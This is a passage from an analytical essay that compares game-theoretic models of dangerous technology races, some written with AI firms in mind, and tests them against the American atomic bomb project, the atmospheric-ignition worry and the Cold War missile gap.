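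The model better supports a different prediction, that the *race* is safe when everyone can see a large gap. The leader can then take every precaution and still probably win. Testing this against history would require evidence of how carefully leaders behaved, which the table omits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the table for a different reason, which is that most states without nuclear weapons never entered the race. Staying out is a plausible response to a large public gap, but the model excludes it by taking entry as given.

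### What the model holds fixed

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the assumption that entry and budgets are fixed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), relaxes part of this assumption. Competitors in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, so their capabilities depend partly on its price. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk of disaster as low as desired, because the others can barely compete and the subsidised one can devote more to safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. But everyone in this model knows everyone else's position, and competitors still cannot enter or fully leave the race.

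The model also fixes in advance what each state knows. Real governments decide what to reveal and try to discover what others are hiding, and both can change the race. Soviet spying, for example, showed Moscow how far behind it was, but it also probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. And if a government reveals its progress only when it expects to benefit, its silence gives rivals some information.

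The model assumes that decisiveness, the third fixed quantity, stays the same throughout a race and that both states know it. In practice, it may rise as the research matures, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think it did for the atomic bomb, and rivals may disagree about it. A state that considers the outcome mostly luck might still cut back on safety if it thinks its rival sees the race as highly decisive and will do the same.

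These limits matter for the article's advice to favour openness early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy near the end. If early openness reveals that two states are nearly level, they may still know it when the race becomes decisive. The model treats each level of decisiveness as a separate race, so it cannot show whether the early benefit would outweigh the later danger. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers against changing their views too much because of any one model, including their own, and recommend testing its assumptions against real races.

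## The view that the size of the lead and the hostility between rivals matter most

In the models discussed so far, each side chooses its level of safety once and then finds out who has won. Real governments can also wait. A state that only partly understands a new weapon can field it now or spend another year learning to control it, and its choice may depend on how far its rival has got. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe circulated as a preliminary draft in November 2022, models a race in which two states face that choice. Each state always knows exactly how far the other has got. The danger they create depends on the size of the lead, the hostility between them and the technology itself.

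### A race in which states can wait

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it either waits or deploys the technology. If nobody ends the race, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Deploying includes how a state uses a technology as well as how it builds one. One of the draft's examples is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order. This made a quick response more likely, but Eisenhower knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

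A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version and doesn't understand it well. The *full implementation risk* is the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster when deployed. The *partial implementation risk* is the smaller chance that a level-2 state's weaker version does. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version is deployed first, and the other is deployed only if the first fails harmlessly. As before, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1.

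The draft's first example starts with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of advancing per period. The level-2 version fails harmlessly 5 percent of the time, and the level-1 version does so half the time. The partial implementation risk is 5 percent.

Suppose enmity is 0.3, the full implementation risk is 18 percent, and the leader is using its weaker version. If the laggard deploys and gets the first turn, it has a 32 percent chance of winning and an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the game's solution, the laggard's expected loss is 0.356 if it deploys now and 0.350 if it waits, so it waits. If the full implementation risk is 15 percent instead, its expected loss is 0.332 if it deploys and 0.347 if it waits, so it deploys. The leader then switches to its own most powerful version, partly to finish the race before the laggard can cause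 a disaster.

The draft puts the first change in behaviour at about 17 percent. Below that, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits, the leader uses its weaker version, and they take the full risk only if they draw level. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and even level rivals use the weaker version. With an enmity of 0.6, the same calculation puts the two changes at about 31 and 34 percent, and the leader never stops using its weaker version. The chance that the whole race ends in disaster is then:

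| Full implementation risk | Disaster risk at enmity 0.3 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 35% | 4% | 8% |

The third row shows that, with the same technology and lead, doubling enmity raises the risk from 4 to 27 percent, because the more hostile laggard is still willing to gamble.

More surprisingly, the columns show that safety research can raise the risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.3, an improvement that cuts the full implementation risk from 25 to 15 percent raises the disaster risk from 4 to 16 percent, because both states now think the powerful version is safe enough to use. The draft calls this risk compensation and suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one. This advice is hard to follow, since nobody would know where the thresholds lie for a real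 weapon. All these figures are also best cases, because where the model allows several equilibria, the draft reports the least dangerous one, which real rivals may not reach.

### Level rivals and frustrated laggards

In that example, a tied race is often more dangerous than one with a leader. With an enmity of 0.3 and a full implementation risk of 25 percent, two states tied at level 2 face a disaster risk of 9 percent, compared with 4 percent when one of them leads. A race with a leader becomes the more dangerous one when the laggard is hostile enough and its technology works well enough.

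The draft's second example has a full implementation risk of 11 percent, a partial risk of 1 percent and much slower progress. If a laggard's technology has an effect, good or bad, in 14 percent of attempts, each attempt has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys anyway, because otherwise the leader will almost certainly win, which the laggard regards as nine-tenths as bad as a disaster. The overall disaster risk is about 41 percent. It falls to about 7 percent if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands.

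With these values, the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8, and a lead becomes very dangerous once enmity is that high. At a moderate enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not the rivals are level.

The general result uses δ₁ for the partial implementation risk and $1-\sigma_1$ for the chance that the less advanced technology does anything at all, which the draft calls *low-tech performance*. Under certain conditions on the other values, there is a threshold τ such that:

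- if $e(1-\sigma_1) \le 2\delta_1$, nobody deploys before level 3 and there is no risk;
- if $e(1-\sigma_1)$ lies between $2\delta_1$ and τ, a level race is riskier;
- if $e(1-\sigma_1) > \tau$, a race with a leader is riskier.

If two level rivals both wait, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose e/2. Deploying the weaker version once removes a share $1-\sigma_1$ of that loss but adds a disaster risk of δ₁. Waiting is therefore better when $e(1-\sigma_1)/2$ is no more than δ₁, which is the first condition.

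For the laggard to deploy its technology, enmity and low-tech performance must also each be high enough on their own. If its technology hardly works, the laggard won't deploy it however much it hates the leader. This is the hopeless laggard required for the table of four cases. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laggard has to compete, but here it can choose not to.

The draft seems to contradict the prediction by Emery-Xu and colleagues that close rivals who can see each other are the most dangerous. Some of the disagreement arises because states in their model choose only once, while a state in the draft can wait, and has reason to when it is level with its rival because it has an even chance of reaching the safe version first. In their model, giving up a little safety also helps most when rivals are level, if decisiveness is high. In the draft, a state's chance of success when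 it deploys doesn't depend on its rival's knowledge, so a small advantage isn't worth more at a tie.

The draft also makes a different comparison, in which a laggard at level 1 joins the leader at level 2. This closes the gap, but the laggard also learns how to deploy more safely. Two rivals tied at level 1 would each have only the dangerous version. The result is therefore evidence that risk can fall when a hostile laggard learns more, but weaker evidence that risk is lower when rivals are close.

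The effect of greater openness depends on where the laggard starts. According to the draft, more openness, such as through better cyber-espionage, could turn hopeless laggards into capable ones and raise the risk sharply. A hostile laggard may pose the least risk when it knows either very little or nearly everything.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as when the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War and accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. The results hold with more than two states too. In a three-way race with moderate enmity and low-tech performance, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than three evenly matched rivals or a single leader. The draft does not systematically test the model against historical races.

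### Leads in patent races

Well before anyone added a shared disaster to the model, economists were studying leads in patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish gets the patent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the multistage version to a 1983 article by Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, which contrasts two possibilities. In *pre-emption*, even a small head start can drive the laggard out, because the laggard can see that the leader will respond to any attempt to catch up. In *leapfrogging*, a single discovery can carry the laggard past the leader, so the laggard has a reason to stay in the race.

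Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled a race between two firms in 1987 and found that both work hardest when the race is close, and that the leader works harder than the follower. Vally Koubi's "Military Technology Races", published in *International Organization* in 1999, applied this kind of analysis to states competing for better weapons.

This research supports the idea that large visible leads discourage laggards, but the harm it measures is mostly money wasted by laggards that duplicate the winner's research and lose, not deaths. Working harder also doesn't necessarily make a firm less careful, since it could respond to a close rival by hiring more engineers and keeping all its safety tests.

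*Safety Not Guaranteed* keeps the speed of research fixed, so it cannot show how effort and caution interact. The paper speculates that if laggards could drop out for good, effort and corner-cutting would both peak just before the laggard gave up. The race would then be most dangerous just before the lead became too large to close.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

If a capable laggard is dangerous, the leader might offer it something to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

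Two states do research towards a breakthrough without knowing how many discoveries it will take. Smaller discoveries are useful along the way, especially to a state that has them to itself. Research costs money and can cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

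Under this bargain, the leader gains a certain victory and fewer accidents, while the laggard gets a stream of tested discoveries for free. Whether both accept it depends on the gap between them. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one numerical example, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, and losing the race carries a penalty of 4 per period. Both sides accept the bargain only when the gap is two discoveries, because the laggard refuses if the gap is one and the leader refuses if it is three or more.

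Lower stakes prevent a deal in that example. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts at every gap but the leader always refuses, because it no longer fears losing enough to share. Higher stakes widen the range of gaps at which the leader will share. The "neither too small nor too large" result also requires the smaller discoveries to be moderately valuable. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up if they are worth little, and no gap produces a deal if they are very valuable.

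The leader could pay the laggard to pause its research instead of sharing knowledge, but this arrangement can fail. During the pause, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and would restart its research before then, so the leader has less reason to pay in the first place. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Cash still works in some cases where sharing does not, and it has the advantage that a race becomes less likely as the gap grows.

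Stafford and Trager also consider a case where the laggard can do research in secret. Some bargains then fail because the leader expects to be cheated. Others survive, particularly when the breakthrough is many discoveries away or accidents are common and damaging, since secret research has to be paid for and an accident would expose it. A bargain therefore does not always need perfect inspection, but the two sides do need to agree roughly on the size of the gap. A side that badly misjudged the gap could refuse a deal that would have suited both.

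### When the leader can attack

A leader that sees a rival catching up can also try to destroy the rival's programme. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), models one state trying to master a weapon and another trying to prevent it. The second state may attack if it sees the programme nearing completion, though it is not itself racing.

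This seriously complicates advice to help a laggard catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up can make a hostile laggard more careful, and the leader's only way to stop it is to deploy first. If the leader can also bomb a laboratory, war may be most likely just before the laggard catches up. Visibility also matters, because a leader that can follow a programme closely knows when its time to act is running out. This danger is separate from disaster risk, since a state could attack a perfectly safe programme.

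### Rising danger and hidden progress

In two models from 2026, rivals respond to each other over time. The models were written with AI firms in mind, although Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both might also apply to states.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only pushing the technology further is dangerous, so once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits. In the simplest example, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at

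$$t = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_0}$$

which is when the hazard reaches α. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Both firms would have been better off stopping together when the hazard reached α − β, because each one's progress also hurts the other. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.4, the race lasts 4.0 units of time instead of 2.3. Growing danger does stop the race, but later than either firm would like.

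A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can remove this limit. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In a version of the model with a constant hazard of 1, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, whereas two racing firms would expect a disaster after one unit.

Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. Faster news then makes it easier to keep racing while waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. Both can still stop together, but only if the average delay is above about 2.3. Stopping first and waiting for the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6. A modest improvement in transparency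 can therefore make matters worse, even when a larger one would help.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than a firm can advance by racing. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If safety research is not too far behind, the leader may pause until the other firm catches up, and then both advance together at speed g.

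If new work stays hidden for a time L before release, a firm that secretly races at the model's full speed of 1 while its rival moves at speed g builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but the lead never closes if both go at full speed.

How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous the technology is. Taking profit, discount and safety values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = 0.5), and assuming a constant hazard whenever the technology is ahead of safety, the formula gives:

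| Hazard | Longest hidden period that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.75, the longest tolerable delay is about a fifth of the time the firms would expect to survive beyond the safe limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased work.

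The table also shows that when the hazard is low, each firm prefers to race even if it can see everything the other does. When the hazard is high, restraint can survive any delay. Greater danger produces more restraint in this model, as it did in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where laggards declined to deploy very risky versions. But in all of these models the rivals know how dangerous the technology is. Two firms that estimated the hazard at 0.4 when it was really 0.9 would race, and seeing each other's progress would not correct the mistake.

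## The view that races are driven by mistaken beliefs and domestic interests

The models so far leave out lasting errors about a rival and treat each state as a single decision-maker that wants to win and avoid a disaster. Critics of these simplifications argue that a rival's real capability often has little effect on how hard a government races. Leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about the rival, or laboratories, armed services and contractors may want a weapon and look for a threat to justify it.

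Haydn Belfield argues that mistaken beliefs about rivals have driven technology races. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler, who never attempted a project on the same scale. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the type that caused the alarm. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and secretly expanded their own programme after the Americans had closed theirs.

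Belfield compares what governments believed with what later evidence showed. This is strong evidence that governments were mistaken, but weaker evidence that their mistakes caused the build-ups, because an air force that already wanted more bombers would have welcomed a high estimate of the enemy's bomber numbers.

Herbert York saw such pressures firsthand as director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and then of the Pentagon's research programme. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), he argued that American decisions had set the pace for most steps in the nuclear arms race, often well before the Soviet Union did anything similar. His experience makes him a good witness to how Americans promoted new weapons, though he could not observe Soviet decisions as directly.

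Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) compares how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, with short-range nuclear weapons as the main case. In the United States, scientists and officers came up with ideas for weapons and then sought support higher up. Soviet leaders more often ordered a new weapon themselves, in response to a foreign one. Domestic pressure therefore explains the American side of the race better than the Soviet side.

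In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used interviews with the designers of missile guidance systems to argue that greater accuracy depended on which laboratories and services wanted it, and was not an automatic result of technical progress. The US Air Force wanted missiles that could hit Soviet missile bases, while the Navy accepted less accuracy in its first submarine missiles, which it intended for use against cities. Both services faced the same Soviet Union, so Soviet capability can't explain the difference. But all three books are better at explaining which weapons a country builds than how carefully it builds them.

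### The fear of a German bomb

The American atomic bomb project is the main test of this view, because the Americans raced against a rival that had largely stopped. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) compares the project with the wartime programmes of Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. In the spring of 1939 French physicists published measurements showing that each split released enough new neutrons to start a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project straight afterwards.

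An article in The New York Review of Books argues that Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German lead, including the discovery of fission in Germany and evidence about German work with heavy water, which is useful in reactors. In 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls urged the British government to build a bomb as a counter-threat. Frisch later said that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that German scientists had very probably had it too. But this was mostly reasoning about what capable people would do. Ord is surprised that the Americans and British did so little to spy on the German programme before the Normandy landings in June 1944.

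American scientists had feared Germany since 1939, but the United States did not fully commit to building an atomic bomb until September 1942. Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the United States spent only about $15 million on the bomb over the next three years. In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for action in Washington. By 1942 American scientists also had good evidence that a bomb would work and people who could persuade the government to pay for it, and the United States spent about $1.8 billion in the three years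 after its full commitment.

By then Germany had dropped out of the race. In June 1942 its leaders decided against a full bomb programme because they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Germany could have afforded the programme, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Its physicists continued smaller reactor experiments until 1945.

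The Americans misjudged German decisions more than German science. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, realised after the war that the physicists should have asked for much more support then. After an accident in the reactor and cuts in priority, they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. For these reasons, Ord thinks a German bomb was a serious threat even with hindsight, while Belfield regards the race as a mistake. Both can be right about different dates, because the gap in reactor research was small in early 1942 and then grew quickly, although the Americans could not see it grow.

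German scientists misjudged the gap too. In 1945 the British interned several of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, the Germans had believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

Both sides, then, overestimated Germany, but correcting their errors could have had opposite effects. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped work had they known that Germany gave up in 1942. He also thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme that year had they known about the American one.

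### Why the work went on

After the Normandy landings, the Americans sent a team of scientists and intelligence officers, the Alsos mission, to find out what Germany had achieved. By November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The team was certain by the following spring, but the American project continued at full speed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was out of the race. He had doubted for some time that Germany could win, given how much work the Americans needed. He said he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood, 2009). He resigned in late 1944, when he learned that they had given up long before, and first explained his reasons publicly in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). According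 to Arjun Makhijani, the authorities did not allow Rotblat to discuss his departure with his colleagues.

Most of the other Manhattan Project scientists stayed. The war with Japan continued, and a bomb might make an invasion unnecessary. Some officials also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share of control over Japan, and to strengthen the American position in talks over Europe. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, gave a domestic reason. Szilard recalled him saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the project.

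Some of these purposes predated the news from Germany. Makhijani notes that planners had specifically suggested the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a target, but had discussed using a bomb against Germany only vaguely. Fear of a German bomb was still real in August 1943, when a government committee warned that Germany might produce a usable bomb first if the war went on too long.

The timing makes it hard to tell how much domestic interests mattered. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, and about half of the spending fell in 1944. When Goudsmit reached his conclusion, the Americans had paid for most of the plants. Finishing the bomb would cost much less than they had spent so far, so a government at war with Japan might have continued even without pressure from Congress or its own laboratories.

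### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

The project's best-known safety decision began in the summer of 1942, when Teller told a meeting in Berkeley that he feared a single atomic test might burn the whole atmosphere. The explosion would create more intense heat than had ever been seen on Earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Their fusion would release energy, heating more air and causing more fusion, and the atmosphere might burn if this process could sustain itself. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

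Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions with Teller, took the warning to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk such a disaster. In the race models, this preference corresponds to an enmity below 1. But if Teller was right, stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, since a secret German test could have caused the same disaster.

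The danger depended on whether very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a runaway reaction was very unlikely, and further calculations convinced Teller. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a later version of the argument, which Teller and two colleagues wrote up in a classified report in 1946. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made a generous guess based on the size of the nuclei. Even with that guess, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

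The three called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air that much. The report's figures imply that heating the smallest dangerous volume of air would have taken the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium.

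The scientists checked the danger by calculation before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, but they had no experimental data on the reaction they feared, the fusion of nitrogen. Researchers measured it only in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

Accounts differ on how certain the scientists were. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before Trinity on whether the explosion would wipe out all life on Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says physicists already knew by then that this was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could rule it out without measurements. The 1946 report fits their account better, because even a year after Trinity it called for more work, on the grounds that the argument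 was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Ord criticises how the scientists reached their answer. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares their work with the calculations for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it released a great deal of energy, making the explosion three times as powerful as predicted. Because the same laboratory made this error later, with more knowledge, Ord doubts that the chance of a serious error in 1945 was below 1 percent.

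The comparison is a little harsh, because the Bravo designers assumed that a possible reaction would not matter, while the 1946 report deliberately exaggerated the reaction it examined. Still, the Bravo test shows that experts can overlook something important. Ord suggests that a second team could have studied the question independently, or a "red team" could have looked for the strongest case against proceeding. The project could have done either without giving up secrecy.

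Germany had surrendered about ten weeks before Trinity, so the race with Germany can't explain why the Americans went ahead without measurements, though it may help explain the secrecy. Any remaining hurry came from the war with Japan, the approaching peace and the project's own timetable.

German leaders heard a similar warning. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could run out of control and did not get a definite answer. According to Speer, Hitler was uneasy about the possibility but also joked about it. Hitler already thought the project offered little benefit. Practical obstacles seem to have mattered more than safety in the German decision.

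### Did growing certainty make the race more dangerous?

The uranium estimates that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate rising decisiveness came only nine months apart. In May 1939, the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In February 1940, Frisch and Peierls put it at "a pound or two". Some of the difference came from a better idea rather than a better calculation, because Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium later used in the Hiroshima bomb.

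By the time of the MAUD report in 1941, scientists had a fair idea of the bomb's size but not of its price:

| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | American bomb, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| Explosive power (tons of TNT) | 3,600 | about 13,000 |
| Cost of the plants | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

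As a bomb came to look more practical, scientists published less. Szilard failed to stop the French from publishing their results in 1939, but he persuaded Fermi to withhold his work on graphite as a reactor material. He also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. The Germans wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, and they never discovered the mistake. Secrecy may have contributed to this, though Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in a leading American journal, which the Germans apparently missed.

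Greater certainty led to greater effort. Ord compares the early decision to fund a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays but a bid that is too low wins nothing. Governments hesitated to fund a bomb until they had evidence that one was possible. This hesitation supports a link between certainty and entry risk. But it is not evidence about decisiveness, because a government can be sure that a bomb will work without knowing whether a month's lead will matter.

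There is less evidence that certainty made the Americans careless. They gained speed mostly by spending more money, trying several ways of enriching uranium and developing two kinds of bomb at once. They built a remote-controlled plant to protect workers from the intense radiation of plutonium separation. They also investigated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere as the crash programme began. Going ahead with Trinity before measuring nitrogen fusion might count as cutting a corner, but no rival was close behind by then. The history therefore gives little support to the claim that decisiveness raises disaster risk.

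### Telling error from interest

A defender of the information models could reply that mistaken beliefs about a rival result from poor information. Reliable reports from Germany in 1942 would have shown the Americans that they were no longer in a close race. Belfield therefore agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues on part of the remedy, since both would expect credible news of a weak or distant rival to calm a race. The models could also include a lasting error by letting each state respond to the gap it believes exists. Domestic interests are harder to include in the models, because better intelligence will not restrain a laboratory or an armed service that wants the weapon anyway.

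One way to tell the two causes apart is to see what happens once a government learns of its mistake. Effort should fall if fear of the rival was driving the programme, but if domestic interests were, it should continue, with supporters finding another justification.

The wartime project offers an example of each outcome. In late 1942 American scientists began to worry that Germany might use radioactive material from a reactor to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 they had started theoretical work on similar weapons of their own, including on which materials the human body would absorb most easily. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try this. The bomb project, which had far more money and people, continued after its original justification had gone. The domestic-interest view predicts this difference, but the bomb's possible use against Japan could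 also explain why the project continued.

A better test would be a case in which a government discovered its error halfway through a build-up and no new enemy replaced the old one. The people involved would also have to learn of the error, which those who want the programme to continue can sometimes prevent. If Rotblat's colleagues did not know why he had left, their staying is weak evidence that learning of the error would not have changed their minds.

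The direction of the errors can also help show whether mistaken beliefs or domestic interests drove a race. Honest ignorance should produce both underestimates and overestimates, while people who gain from a build-up have reason to exaggerate the threat. The American record is mixed. U.S. intelligence overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles but expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. The missile gap is closer to the test described above, because the United States discovered that error in 1961, while it was still building missiles against the same rival.

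## Does hiding capability calm a rival or alarm it?

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, and the United States went on to build more than a thousand. From the 1970s South Africa hid its work on atomic bombs, and none of its neighbours tried to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues put both cases in the private-information row of their table and explain the different outcomes by the size of the gap. The declassified records point to other differences, mainly whether the rival knew there was a programme to worry about and whether it could have responded.

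### The missile gap

The Soviet Union won the race to a working intercontinental missile. It announced a successful test in August 1957, and the United States followed in 1958. The "missile gap" was a separate claim that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles ready to fire than the United States. This was false, and the United States soon had more deployed missiles.

Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June, although they had found little new evidence over the winter.

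The American estimates were poorly supported from the start. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) projected that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and could have 500 two or three years after that. The analysts had only four launches from the new Soviet test range to work from, and two of those had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that the missile's flight tests had not even begun. The analysts had chosen 500 arbitrarily to represent a "substantial" force and then estimated how soon the Soviet Union could have that many, without forecasting how many Soviet leaders wanted.

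The 1958 estimate that replaced it, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (since published by the State Department), moved the date for 500 missiles to 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that these figures measured Soviet capacity, not expected stockpiles. Readers can easily overlook such a caveat. In 1959, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

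From early 1960 the estimates forecast how many launchers the Soviet Union would actually have. The first, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was mainly the work of the CIA's Edward Proctor, and it started an open dispute with the Air Force. The table compares these forecasts with the numbers the CIA worked out later in the decade. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter, but the mid-1961 figures in the second row come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for the CIA's Robert Amory.

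| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA figure) | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

In February 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 fell within the range that the other agencies accepted, and even the bottom of that range was 35 times too high. The Air Force disagreed with the others mainly about the later years, for which there was the least evidence. That August the Army and Navy gave the lowest forecasts, 50 launchers for mid-1961 and 200 for mid-1963, but these were also too high.

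Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, which ran America's bombers and intercontinental missiles and was the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had some reason to prefer low numbers, so their more accurate estimates may partly reflect their own interests. These interests can explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high. Soviet secrecy is the obvious cause of that error.

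There were already signs that the Soviet force was small. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by that August. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as half a million construction workers, who should have been hard to hide. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range.

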